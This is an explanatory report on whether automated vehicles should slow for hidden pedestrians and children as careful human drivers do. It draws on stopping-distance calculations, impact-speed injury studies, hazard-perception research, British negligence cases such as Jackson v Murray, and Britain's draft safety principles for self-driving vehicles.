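# Should automated vehicles drive like a careful human? Anticipatory caution around pedestrians and cyclists

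## What is anticipatory caution, and why does approach speed matter?

Anticipatory caution in driving means changing speed, position or readiness because a danger is likely, before it appears. On a residential street at school drop-off, for example, cars may be stopped nose to tail along both kerbs while children climb out on the pavement side. Nobody is in the road, so a driver approaching at the speed limit has nothing to brake for yet. A careful driver slows anyway, moves towards the middle of the road if nothing is coming the other way, and holds a foot over the brake, because a child could step out between two cars and be in the lane within a second or so.

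### Reaction and anticipation

Anticipation determines how fast a car is going and where it is on the road when a child steps into view. From then on the driver has to react, and what matters is how soon they notice the child and how hard they brake or steer. People can be good at reacting and poor at anticipating, or the reverse. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have quicker reflexes but old drivers have much better safety records. The comparison is loose, since the two groups also differ in when and where they drive, but it does show that quick reflexes alone do not make a driver safe.

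Pedestrians and cyclists are called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them. A latent hazard is a danger that has not appeared but that the scene makes likely, such as a child who may be standing behind a parked van. The van causes an occlusion, meaning that it blocks the view. A conflict begins when two road users will collide unless one of them changes course or speed. Approach speed is the vehicle's speed at that moment, and response time is the time from the first sign of the conflict to the start of braking or steering.

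In an automated vehicle, software does all the driving, at least within set conditions, without human supervision. Engineers commonly divide that software into stages. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar and laser sensors to identify surrounding objects and road users and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each road user may go over the next few seconds. Planning then uses this information to set the vehicle's path and speed. The part of the software that makes this choice is called the driving policy.

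When an automated vehicle reacts to a child, it goes through the stages in order. The sensors detect the child, the software predicts that the child will cross, and the vehicle brakes. Anticipation is harder to assign to a stage. If a van hides the child from the sensors, the software has no movement to predict, and a policy that responds only to detected road users won't slow the vehicle for that child. To be cautious here, the vehicle needs either an explicit allowance for what the van may hide or a policy that has learned to drive slowly on such streets.

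### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs in order to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance in metres the vehicle travels from when the hazard first appears until it stops, v is the approach speed in metres per second, t is the response time in seconds, and a is the braking deceleration in metres per second squared, which the formula treats as constant. The term v·t is the distance the vehicle travels at its approach speed before the brakes act. The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance, because the vehicle takes v/a seconds to stop and its average speed over that time is v/2. Since this term depends on the square of v, doubling the approach speed quadruples the braking distance.

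The figures below use t = 1 second and a = 7 m/s², which are round assumptions for an alert driver who brakes hard on a dry road. Rain or distraction would lengthen the distances. The last column is for a child who steps out 13.5 metres ahead and a driver who does not swerve.

| Approach speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
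| 20 km/h | 5.6 m | 2.2 m | 7.8 m | stops well short |
| 30 km/h | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m | stops just short |
| 40 km/h | 11.1 m | 8.8 m | 19.9 m | 34 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 13.9 m | 13.8 m | 27.7 m | 50 km/h |

Both drivers are equally alert and react equally quickly. At 30 km/h, the car stops about 20 centimetres short of the child. At 50 km/h, the car reaches that point before the driver has begun to brake, and it hits the child at full speed.

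A machine may respond faster than a person, but at this distance that does not make up for the higher speed. The human driver in the table travelling at the lower speed does not hit the child, even with a full second's delay. At 50 km/h, a car with no delay at all (t = 0), which no system can achieve, still needs 13.8 metres to stop and hits the child at about 7 km/h. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review of the evidence on speed and injury by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, describes a calculation with more realistic values. Hasegawa and colleagues, modelling automatic emergency braking in head-on crashes, allowed 0.2 seconds from the system's judgement to the start of braking and another half second for the deceleration to build up to 8.8 m/s². With those values, a car stops from 50 km/h in about 17 metres and hits the child at 29 km/h, a large improvement on 50 km/h.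 Had the child appeared 20 metres ahead, the machine would have stopped in time, while a human driver at the same speed would have hit the child at about 37 km/h.

Besides slowing down, a driver can prepare by holding a foot over the brake, which shortens t, or by moving away from the parked cars. Moving away doesn't change d, but it means the child has further to go before reaching the car's path, and it often lets the driver see a little further into the gaps.

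### Impact speed and injury

When braking fails to prevent a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the car usually hits them at close to its travelling speed. The Road Safety Foundation cites German crash data in which cars slowed on average by only 6 km/h before hitting a pedestrian and 3 km/h before hitting a cyclist. These averages understate what braking achieves in general, because crash data exclude drivers who braked in time.

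*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled 20 studies, of which 15 dealt with deaths and covered 36,138 people hit by the front of a vehicle. Each additional km/h of impact speed raised the odds of death by 11 per cent on average (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 12). Because these increases compound, the odds grow nearly eightfold between 30 and 50 km/h. The risk of death was about 5 per cent at 30 km/h, 13 per cent at 40 and 29 per cent at 50, and it reached one half at 59 km/h.

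The evidence for how steeply this curve rises is stronger than the evidence for the risk at any given speed. Crash investigators tend to collect severe cases, which inflates the estimated risk, and only five of the 20 studies weighted their samples to correct for this. Hussain and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and smaller effects in later studies. One Japanese study supplied 32,614 of the pedestrians, but leaving it out hardly changed the result.

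Newer American estimates of the risk of death are much lower. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes, nearly all from 2015 to 2022, and weighted them to match national totals. At 50 km/h the risk of death was only 10 per cent, about a third of the pooled estimate for that speed. But the risk rises just as steeply with speed. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary by Monfort and Mueller's employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a 1 per cent risk of death at 20 mph (32 km/h) and 19 per cent at 35 mph (56 km/h). Anyone who builds one of these curves into a driving policy should treat the absolute percentages as rough.

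The risk of death also understates the danger at low speed. At the same 20 mph, the IIHS puts the risk of serious injury at 18 per cent. "Serious" means level 3 or above on a six-level medical scale, such as a broken bone that pierces the skin. Monfort and Mueller found that the risk of serious injury or death passed 10 per cent at 24 km/h and 50 per cent at 49 km/h. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) puts the 10 per cent point at 29 km/h for Germany. Tall American vehicles probably explain much of the gap, since the American risk curve for an ordinary car is close to the German one. As impact speed rises from 15 to 35 mph, the risk of serious injury rises from 9 to 52 per cent with a car of median height and from 11 to 91 per cent with a median pickup.

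The evidence consistently indicates that being hit at a given speed is more dangerous for older people. Tefft (2013), in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, used American crashes from 1994 to 1998 and found that a 70-year-old faced about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 11.8 mph (19 km/h) faster. On that estimate, a 30 km/h impact is roughly as likely to kill the 70-year-old as a 49 km/h impact is to kill the 30-year-old. The vehicles in those crashes are now very old, but Monfort and Mueller also found that the odds of serious injury rose by about 3 per cent with each year of age.

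The evidence for children is much weaker, and a risk curve for adults is not a safe substitute, which is a problem on a school street. Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16, because a child's height changes which part of the body the vehicle strikes, and Lübbe and colleagues excluded everyone under 15. The pooled analysis mixed ages, and adding age to its model did not improve the fit, so it offers no separate curve for children. The studies that include children do not all agree. British data reviewed by the Road Safety Foundation show a lower risk of death for child pedestrians than for those aged 15 and over. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues used German crash reconstructions and found that children had a higher risk of injury than young adults. Both findings may be true, since one concerns death and the other injury.

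*Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, a study of American crashes from 2016 to 2020, found lower rates of pedestrian injury among children than among adults aged 20 to 39, but identified the dart-out, in which a person runs suddenly into the road, as a particular hazard for the youngest children. A dart-out leaves a vehicle little distance in which to react.

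The experts convened by the Road Safety Foundation looked for speeds at which no more than 10 per cent of collisions would kill or seriously injure someone. They chose a maximum of 20 mph wherever cars mix with pedestrians or cyclists, and 10 mph (16 km/h) around schools, hospitals and other places where these people are especially numerous or fragile. They used the 10 per cent threshold partly for practical reasons, because there are too few serious injuries at lower speeds to draw reliable risk curves. On the assumptions used in the table, a car at 10 mph stops in about 6 metres.

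### Four benchmarks

The instruction to "drive like a human" is ambiguous unless it specifies which human. At least four standards could apply, and they would lead to different driving on the school street.

Traffic statistics average over all drivers, including those who are tired, speeding or looking at a phone. That average is a reasonable benchmark for whether a fleet of automated vehicles causes fewer injuries per kilometre than the traffic it replaces. It is less useful for judging how the fleet drives on a single street, because a fleet can beat the average overall just by avoiding drunk and distracted driving, and still pass schools too fast.

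An always-attentive driver has eyes on the road and no impairment. In the formula, attention keeps the reaction time t short but does not determine the speed v. Engineers often use a reference driver model, a mathematical stand-in for a human driver, to judge what a human could have avoided. If they start an attentive model at the automated vehicle's own approach speed, they compare only reactions and do not test whether a person would have been going that fast.

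A careful and competent driver, a standard that also appears in law, is attentive and skilled and takes due care, which includes slowing for latent hazards. After a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company compared the vehicle with a "fully attentive" driver, while Koopman told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and not needed a panic stop. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 survey, similarly holds that a reference driver should identify a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily intense response. It excludes less skilled drivers because a bad reference would let an unsatisfactory vehicle pass.

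Someone still has to decide how slow "careful" is. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that existing models of the careful and competent driver are sets of rules that cover encounters involving one to three road users, and proposes extracting a baseline from large-scale recordings of human driving instead. Recordings can cover far busier scenes, but they also include careless driving, so unless someone selects the careful drivers, the baseline moves back towards the average.

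Automated vehicles could be held to the best a machine could do, a standard that isn't based on human driving. That standard depends on the sensors, the computing time, the brakes and how much delay people will accept, and meeting it need not resemble careful human driving. Suppose a child may step out 5 metres ahead. With a response time of 1 second and the same brakes as before, a human can be sure of stopping in time only at 14 km/h or less. A machine that responds in 0.2 seconds can be sure of it at about 25 km/h. It is an open question whether the machine should match the careful driver's speed or the careful driver's safety margin. At 25 km/h the machine can still stop within 5 metres, but if it detects the child late, it will hit the child harder than it would at 14 km/h.

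## How well do human drivers anticipate pedestrians and cyclists?

Psychologists call the skill behind anticipatory caution "hazard perception" or "hazard anticipation". *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for the Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, divides it into detecting a hazard, judging how serious the threat is, and choosing a response. A driver can fail at any of these. For example, a driver who never glances at the gap between two parked vans and one who glances but decides that nobody is likely to be there may both carry on at 50 km/h, and they would look the same to someone watching from the kerb.

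### Cues and experience

To anticipate a latent hazard, drivers have to rely on cues that tend to accompany it. A ball rolling into the road may have a child running after it. A bus at a stop hides passengers who may cross in front of it, and a cyclist who glances over one shoulder may be about to pull out. *Knowing me, knowing you*, a study of drivers who had lost part of their visual field, placed such cues in a simulated town. Some straight stretches of road had a zebra crossing, a bus stop or a playground, so that drivers with a good understanding of traffic could expect hazards there.

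Experience teaches drivers which cues matter. *Self-explaining roads*, a paper on visual cognition and road design, describes this as learning the regularities of road scenes. It cites a study by Crundall and Underwood in which experienced drivers adapted their scanning to the type of road, while novices scanned every road in much the same way. When Borowsky and colleagues showed drivers films of traffic, everyone looked at the conspicuous objects, but only the experienced drivers also looked at inconspicuous ones relevant to driving. Training also seems to help. *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability* reports that police drivers search the road more widely than other drivers of the same age and experience.

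A child hidden behind a parked van is unlikely to make up for a driver's poor anticipation. *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* reports that children find it especially hard to notice approaching vehicles hidden by parked cars. Even so, research on child pedestrian accidents has been biased toward studying what the child does, as *Young drivers perception of adult and child pedestrians* points out.

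### Latent hazards in the simulator

The best-known experiments on latent hazards come from Donald Fisher's group at the University of Massachusetts. In *The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age*, Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues (2003) tested 72 drivers in three groups of 24: novices aged 16 or 17 with at most six months' experience, experienced drivers aged 19 to 29, and experienced drivers aged 60 to 75. Each driver wore a head-mounted eye tracker and sat in a real car facing three large screens. They drove through 16 simulated risky situations, of which the paper reports six.

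In one of these, a truck stood at the roadside just before a marked pedestrian crossing and hid anyone who might step out in front of it. The researchers checked whether the driver looked at the truck's front edge, where a pedestrian would come into view. The table gives this result, the results for the two other measures that involved pedestrians or crossings, and the overall figure for all seven.

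| Behaviour | Novices, 16–17 | Experienced, 19–29 | Experienced, 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked past the truck hiding the crossing | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Looked at a pedestrian likely to make the car ahead brake | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
| Stopped before a crossing where a hedge hid the pavement | 45.5% | 59.1% | 95.7% |
| All seven measures | 25.8% | 40.1% | 69.6% |

The groups were small, and the 9.5 per cent of novices who looked past the truck were just two drivers out of 21. No single measure separated the novices from the younger experienced drivers with statistical confidence; the difference emerged only across all seven measures. The older group stood out much more clearly. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that older drivers look harder to compensate for poorer sight and slower reactions. Older drivers' rate of fatal crashes, they note, was about the same as that of drivers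 in their early twenties, so looking more does not by itself make one group safer than another.

No pedestrian stepped out from behind the truck, because the researchers feared that drivers would become unnaturally watchful if the dangers materialised. The experiment therefore did not measure who would have stopped in time. The participants were also following a lead car, which may have taken up some of their attention. Still, even in the most watchful group, more than four drivers in ten did not look at the place where a pedestrian would have appeared.

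### From looking to slowing

Glancing at a possible hazard protects a pedestrian only if the driver then responds to it. Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier simulator test of a training programme for young drivers, in which a truck waiting to turn left hid the oncoming traffic. None of the untrained drivers braked, and only 30 per cent of the trained ones did.

Looking ahead for hazards seems to make drivers more likely to slow down. Muttart, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Anticipatory Glancing and Risk Mitigation of Novice Drivers*, compared novices with exemplary experienced drivers on simulated bends. The experienced drivers glanced ahead more often and began to slow earlier. Novices who anticipated the hazard were much more likely than other novices to act on it. Another simulator study, *Are experienced drivers more likely than novice drivers to benefit*, found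 that experienced drivers tended to crash less, apparently because they had slowed more by the time they were 10 metres from the hazard.

Some video studies seem to contradict the Massachusetts result. In several of the studies cited in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, young novices spotted hazards about as soon as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond, and their response depended heavily on how risky they judged the hazard to be. Differences in the kind of hazard probably explain much of the disagreement. Any driver will notice a car pulling out, but only one who has thought about what may be behind a parked truck will watch its front edge. Experience makes more difference when the hazard is latent or hidden but predictable, according to research cited in *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness*.

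Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context*, tried to separate expecting a hazard from responding to it. They randomly assigned 225 drivers to one of two tests. In one, drivers responded as soon as they saw a hazard developing in a film. In the other, the film stopped just before the hazard developed and drivers had to say what would happen next. Experienced drivers did better than novices on both. Drivers who had been in collisions responded more slowly than other drivers on the first test, but their predictions on the second were not significantly worse. The researchers infer that these drivers' difficulty may lie in the decision they make after perceiving a hazard. The evidence is indirect, because different people took the two tests and a sample of this size may be too small to detect a real difference in prediction.

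An earlier comparison of British, Spanish and Chinese drivers supports the same conclusion. British drivers responded faster to filmed hazards, but the national differences disappeared when drivers only had to predict what would happen next. Ventsislavova and colleagues think that people used to dangerous traffic have a higher threshold for calling something a hazard. If they are right, a driver may expect a pedestrian to step out and still not slow down, because other local drivers don't slow down either.

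### Hazard-perception tests and crash risk

Several countries, including Britain and Australia, require learners to pass a video test of hazard perception. On the whole, drivers who do badly on these tests crash more often, as we would expect if anticipation prevents crashes, but the differences are mostly modest.

The strongest association comes from *Attempts at the practical on road driving test* (Boufous and colleagues, 2011), a study of New South Wales drivers aged 17 to 24 in their first year on a provisional licence. Those who had failed the hazard test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash over the following year as those who passed first time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). The increase appeared only in men, who were 2.5 times as likely to crash. Raftery and Wundersitz consider this the best estimate available because it is based on official test results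 and police crash records for 20,822 drivers. But repeated failure may reflect something broader than poor anticipation. Women who had failed the practical driving test at least four times also had about twice the usual crash risk, and Raftery and Wundersitz suggest looking at language comprehension and risk-taking as well.

Queensland drivers who scored below a cut-off on a hazard perception test were 25 per cent more likely to crash during the next year, according to Horswill, Hill and Wetton's *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing* (2015). The confidence interval ran from 6 to 48 per cent, and the drivers reported their own crashes. An American study by Thomas and colleagues, which used police records, found no correlation between hazard perception scores and crashes.

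Britain introduced its hazard perception test while Wells and colleagues were following successive groups of new drivers, so they could compare drivers who had taken it with drivers who had not. The size of the benefit is unclear. Raftery and Wundersitz report that the research found 3 per cent fewer crashes of the kinds that anticipation might prevent, while Ventsislavova and colleagues report that it found a 17.4 per cent reduction in first-year crash involvement. About half the drivers answered the first questionnaire, and they may not have been typical of new drivers.

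These studies count crashes in general, so they do not show how much anticipation protects pedestrians and cyclists. The tests also record only button presses or predictions, and a person who presses a button promptly may still be unwilling to slow down and lose a few seconds on the road. In one small study that does connect test scores with everyday driving, Botzer and colleagues used a phone app to monitor 33 students for six weeks and found that those with worse scores braked harshly more often. These students may have noticed hazards late, but driving faster could also explain the harsh braking.

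### Measured speeds

Roadside measurements record how drivers behave when nobody has asked them to look for hazards. Thompson, Fraser and Howarth (1985) measured drivers' speeds at five junior schools in Nottingham. Davis reports in *Speeds of drivers in the presence of child pedestrians* that drivers did not change speed significantly when a child was present, and that they went faster when an adult was there than when the roadside was empty. Davis also describes a Swedish study of marked crossings, in which the pedestrian's age had no effect on drivers' speed or on whether they gave way.

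*Discrepancy between actual and estimated speeds of drivers* (Harré, 2003) compares how fast drivers went with how fast drivers said they would go in three situations: with no children present, with children playing with a ball on the pavement, and with children waiting to cross. Harré recorded 1,446 vehicle speeds on a main road in Auckland and analysed 93 replies from drivers she questioned at a petrol station about 500 metres away.

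| Situation | Average measured speed | Average speed drivers said they would go |
|---|---|---|
| No children | 55.6 km/h | 56.4 km/h |
| Children playing with a ball | 54.3 km/h | 39.3 km/h |
| Children waiting to cross | 52.8 km/h | 34.0 km/h |

The drivers estimated their speed accurately for the empty road but were badly wrong when children were present. They said they would slow by 22 km/h for children waiting to cross, but the measured drop was less than 3 km/h. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, slowing from 55.6 to 52.8 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 32.5 metres to 30. Slowing by about 22 km/h, to 34 km/h, would shorten it to just under 16 metres.

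Harré's result is an average, which would be the same whether every driver slowed slightly or a careful minority, roughly one in eight, slowed to 34 km/h and the rest kept their speed. Speed measurements also don't show whether a driver moved a foot to the brake, so some of the Auckland drivers may have been readier to stop than their speed suggests.

More recent observations also show little adjustment but are harder to interpret. *Research on a Pedestrian Crossing Intention Recognition Model* (2020) reports average vehicle speeds of 30 to 31 km/h near pedestrians at the roadside, with no significant change in the moments before the pedestrians crossed. The drivers may already have slowed before the period analysed. In a simulator experiment described in *Investigating the Effect of School Bus Stopping Process on Driver Behavior*, knowing the rules made little difference, as drivers approached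 a school bus at 51 km/h on average, and at 49 km/h after learning the regulations on stopping for one.

Parked cars are the main exception. *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* cites several on-road studies in which average speeds were lower where cars were parked along the street. It also describes a simulator experiment by Edquist and colleagues in which drivers slowed down and moved away from a row of parked cars. A careful driver would do the same in case a child stepped out, but parked cars also narrow the street, and these drivers may only have been trying not to scrape a wing mirror. If so, the caution would disappear on a wide street where parked cars block just as much of the view.

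### How rare careful driving is

Drivers fail in two different ways. They often don't think about people hidden from view. In the Massachusetts simulator, most drivers never looked past the truck. They also often don't slow for children they can see, as in Auckland, even though the drivers who answered the questionnaire there knew, or at least claimed, that they should slow down a great deal.

Either failure is enough to make driving as humans do different from driving as careful humans do. On the Auckland road, a driving policy that matched the average driver would travel at about 53 km/h past children waiting to cross, while one that did what drivers said they would do would travel at 34 km/h. Driving at the lower speed was uncommon there, and it would make up a small share of the examples available to a policy trained on recordings of similar traffic. The size of that share is uncertain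 because the clearest measurements come from two cities and date from 1985 and 2003, and speed limits, street layouts and driving habits have changed since. Neither set of measurements shows which drivers had noticed the children. *Drivers' performance assessment approaching pedestrian crossings*, a more recent field study in Florence, describes the same gap in earlier naturalistic research, which recorded how the vehicle moved but not where the driver looked. Newer studies combine eye trackers with vehicle recorders on real roads, so researchers can check whether the same driver looked and then slowed.

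Simulators have the opposite weakness, because they can record every glance but nobody gets hurt. Their design also affects the results. In the earlier field-of-view experiment, all drivers avoided more hazards with a wider display, even though the hazards appeared only in the part of the screen that the narrow display also showed. Three studies cited by Ventsislavova and colleagues give some support to video tests, since people with better scores also got better ratings from examiners when driving on public roads. These studies are better evidence for the ranking of drivers than for any particular percentage, such as the share who look past a truck.

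Almost all the evidence above concerns pedestrians or hidden traffic, and there is much less on cyclists. A cyclist riding ahead is usually in full view, and the danger is that they will swerve round a pothole or an opening car door. A careful driver prepares for this by leaving more room as well as slowing down. The speeds of cars passing children on a pavement don't show how many drivers do this.

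## What does the law ask of drivers and of automated vehicles?

If the measurements from Auckland and Nottingham are typical, most drivers barely slow for children at the roadside, yet several countries require them to slow down. In Germany, §3(2a) of the national road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung) requires drivers to behave towards children, older people and people who need help in a way that rules out any danger to them, in particular by reducing speed and being ready to brake. A driver can breach this duty without touching anyone, because it covers danger as well as injury.

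The German rule does not specify a speed, and it does not make clear what a driver must do when a child may be hidden behind a van. Under §3(2), drivers also may not go so slowly that they obstruct traffic unless they have a good reason. A child on the kerb is presumably a good reason, but slowing for a row of parked cars on an empty street at midnight would be harder to defend.

Austria has a nearly identical duty. According to the text on JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, road users may normally assume that others will obey the traffic rules. They may not assume this of children, people with a white stick, people with an obvious physical impairment, or anyone whose behaviour shows that they cannot understand the dangers of traffic. Drivers must therefore slow down and be ready to brake around these people. A driving policy that predicted every pedestrian would wait for a gap would build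 in an assumption about children that Austrian drivers are not allowed to make.

Britain puts most of its guidance in the Highway Code, the official handbook for road users. The High Court judgment *Mohammed Mashuk Miah v Doctor Hayley Jones & Anor* (2024), about a man hit after leaving a bus, quotes three rules from the October 2017 edition. Rule 125 describes the speed limit as an absolute maximum and tells drivers always to slow down when sharing the road with pedestrians and cyclists, "particularly children". Rule 223 tells them to look out for people getting off a bus and crossing. On country roads, Rule 154 tells them to make sure they can stop within the distance they can see to be clear.

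Rule 154 works well for a blind bend but does little to protect someone hidden behind a parked van. The lane beside the van may be clear for a hundred metres, so a driver at 50 km/h can satisfy the rule while a hidden child is standing two steps from the car's path. To protect that child, the driver has to rely on the more general advice in rule 125.

### Real risks and mere possibilities

When an injured pedestrian sues a driver in Britain, the court must decide whether the driver was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonably careful driver would have been. Judges still describe this reasonably careful driver as the Court of Appeal did in *Moore v Poyner* (1975), as someone with common sense and experience of how pedestrians, particularly children, are likely to behave. They also assume that this driver knows the principles of the Highway Code.

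A careful driver does not have to guard against everything that could happen. In *Foskett v Mistry* (1984), quoted in a later judgment published by The National Archives, Lord Justice May held that a driver who takes no precaution is negligent if the possibility of danger is "reasonably apparent", but need not take extraordinary precautions against a mere possibility that would never occur to a reasonable person. The High Court adds that judges should not hold anyone to the standard of an ideal driver or use hindsight. Most cases about hidden pedestrians therefore depend on what cues the driver had.

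The driver in the UK Supreme Court case *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) had plenty of cues. On a January evening in 2004, a school minibus stopped on an unlit country road in north-east Scotland, with its headlights and hazard lights on, to let out a 13-year-old girl and her twin sister. Mr Murray was driving the other way at about 50 mph, under a 60 mph limit. He could see the bus for at least 200 metres and had seen the school bus on that road before, but he did not slow down. The girl came out from behind the bus, paused briefly, took a step or two and ran. His car hit her at about 50 mph and severely injured her. She had been in his line of sight for about a second and a half, but he did not notice her until the impact. He said in court that the risk of children running out was irrelevant because it was "not his fault".

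The trial judge, Lord Tyre, accepted that Murray could not have reacted in time once the girl appeared, but found him negligent for how he had driven before that. A careful driver would have realised that children might be getting off, watched for them, and driven at 30 to 40 mph, staying at or below 40 for at least the last 100 metres. In a passage quoted in the UKSC Blog's *Case Preview*, Lord Tyre wrote that drivers should go slowly enough to have "a reasonable opportunity to react" if a child tried to cross.

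His calculation shows that a slower approach would have saved the girl even if Murray had never braked. A car covers 100 metres in 4.47 seconds at 50 mph and in 5.59 seconds at 40 mph. Lord Tyre found that the extra 1.12 seconds would have been enough for her to get across the car's path before it arrived.

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that Murray had been negligent. The parties disputed the girl's share of the responsibility, because British courts reduce an injured person's damages by that share. Lord Tyre had put it at 90 per cent, and the Scottish appeal judges at 70. The Supreme Court cut it to 50 per cent by three votes to two. Lord Reed, for the majority, gave weight to the harm a car can do at speed and to the poor light in which a 13-year-old had to judge how fast it was coming. Lord Hodge, dissenting, thought the appeal judges had been entitled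 to blame her more. But he accepted that Murray, though well within the speed limit, had been negligent in not slowing by at least 10 mph for a foreseeable risk.

The bus driver, however, did not think the car was going too fast, and an experienced driver waiting two vehicles behind the bus told the police that the girl was entirely responsible. Lord Hodge suggested that the witnesses had concentrated on the moment of the accident. Their view fits the evidence that ordinary drivers tend not to see a stopped bus as a reason to slow down.

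### Two drivers, 5 mph apart

*Liability in road traffic accidents involving pedestrians* (Worthington and Madan, 2022), a talk by two barristers, describes two later cases that show how much depends on the cues. In *AB v Main* (2015), a boy of eight was playing with others on a pavement in Hale, near Liverpool, with no adult in charge. The driver saw the boys in good time but kept going at 30 mph or just under, and the eight-year-old ran into the road. The judge held that before she reached the boys, she should have taken her foot off the accelerator, covered the brake, slowed to 25 mph at most and moved out towards the centre line. He found her liable but reduced the boy's damages by 20 per cent.

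In *Chan v Peters* (2021), a 17-year-old jogged out from behind a parked car outside a school. He was visible for 0.6 seconds. The driver was doing about 25 mph in a 30 mph zone, had not slowed for the school and was not covering the brake. The court still found that she had not been negligent. It was not the end of the school day, nobody was getting on or off the bus parked nearby, and two students waving from across the road did not create a real possibility that someone would run out.

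At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car travels 6.7 metres in that time. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a driver could have stopped within that distance only at about 11 mph or less. This is close to the 10 mph that the Road Safety Foundation's experts chose for areas around schools. The experts were choosing speeds that would limit injuries whatever mistakes people made, while the court had to decide whether a particular driver was to blame. But a standard for automated vehicles copied from negligence law would permit speeds that leave a hidden pedestrian little chance of avoiding a collision.

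Earlier judges also declined to require drivers to slow to a crawl. The case note *kite v nolan 1982*, from Road Traffic Accident Law, describes a driver who passed an ice-cream van and a line of parked cars at about 15 mph and hit a five-year-old boy who ran out between them. He could have avoided the boy only by driving at less than 5 mph, and the trial judge did not think him negligent.

The law may require a driver to do more than drive slowly when a child is in plain view. According to Road Traffic Accident Law's *The site of the accident*, the driver in *O'Connor v Stuttard* (2011) knew that young children often played in the street and drove slowly past a boy, but the boy stepped backwards off the pavement. The trial judge thought the driver had done enough. The Court of Appeal held that he should have made sure the boy knew he was there before going past, by sounding the horn if necessary.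 Worthington and Madan quote one of the appeal judges, who called this an "exacting burden" and justified it by children's vulnerability and unpredictability. An automated vehicle would struggle to meet this burden if it could not tell whether a child had noticed it, even if it slowed perfectly.

### From cases to a speed

Trial judges often decide the fastest a careful driver would have gone in the circumstances, which Worthington and Madan call the "maximum non-negligent speed". It was 40 mph in Jackson and 25 mph in AB v Main. Engineers could use such a speed as the approach speed in a reference driver model.

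But developers have no table of these speeds to copy. Worthington and Madan warn that each case depends on its facts and that earlier decisions are often of limited use in predicting the next. In *Stewart v Glaze* (2009), Mr Justice Coulson cautioned courts against letting experts turn reaction times and stopping distances into a rigid formula for judging a driver. A driving policy needs some rule, explicit or learned, for choosing a speed in every scene, so its developers cannot leave the question as open as a judge can.

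A claimant also has to show that the excess speed made a difference. Suppose a driver was doing 35 mph where 25 was the maximum, and the car would have hit the pedestrian at either speed. Court of Appeal judges have disagreed about who must then prove whether the slower impact would have caused less injury. Speeding earlier in the journey doesn't count against drivers just because it put them at the scene at the moment of the collision. The High Court explains this as the "coincidence of location" fallacy, which arises if a driver speeds, slows to a proper speed and then has a collision that is not their fault. Jackson seems different, because Murray was still going too fast for the hazard in front of him.

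These claims reach a court only after someone has been hurt. If a driver passes a stopped school bus at 50 mph every evening without hitting anyone, no judge will rule on what speed would have been reasonable. That may be one reason so few drivers slow down.

### Britain's standard for machines

A regulator deciding whether to allow an automated vehicle on the road has to judge its driving in advance. In their joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three standards. The vehicle could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver.

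The three standards would apply differently where a child is hidden from view. A vehicle could meet a standard based on average safety and still drive fast past schools. Under the fault standard, much would depend on who was to blame, and the driver in Chan bore no blame. Only the competent and careful driver standard requires slowing for what might happen, and even that depends on how regulators interpret the wording.

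Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. The Commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The government then in office proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. In its consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported this and 39 per cent opposed it.

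Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test of whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles to guide the assessment. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. The secretary must also report every year on how the vehicles are performing.

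The government published a draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), for a consultation that ran until September. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would come before it for approval in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome.

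### The draft principles

The draft has ten principles, all describing behaviour. Principle 3, that vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", is the closest to anticipatory caution, and the explanation beneath it covers potential hazards as well as existing ones. A child who may be behind a van is a potential hazard, so it would be hard to show that a vehicle met this principle if it did nothing until its sensors detected the child. The draft does not specify how likely a potential hazard has to be before the vehicle must act. British judges have answered that question case by case, using the terms "real risk" and "mere possibility".

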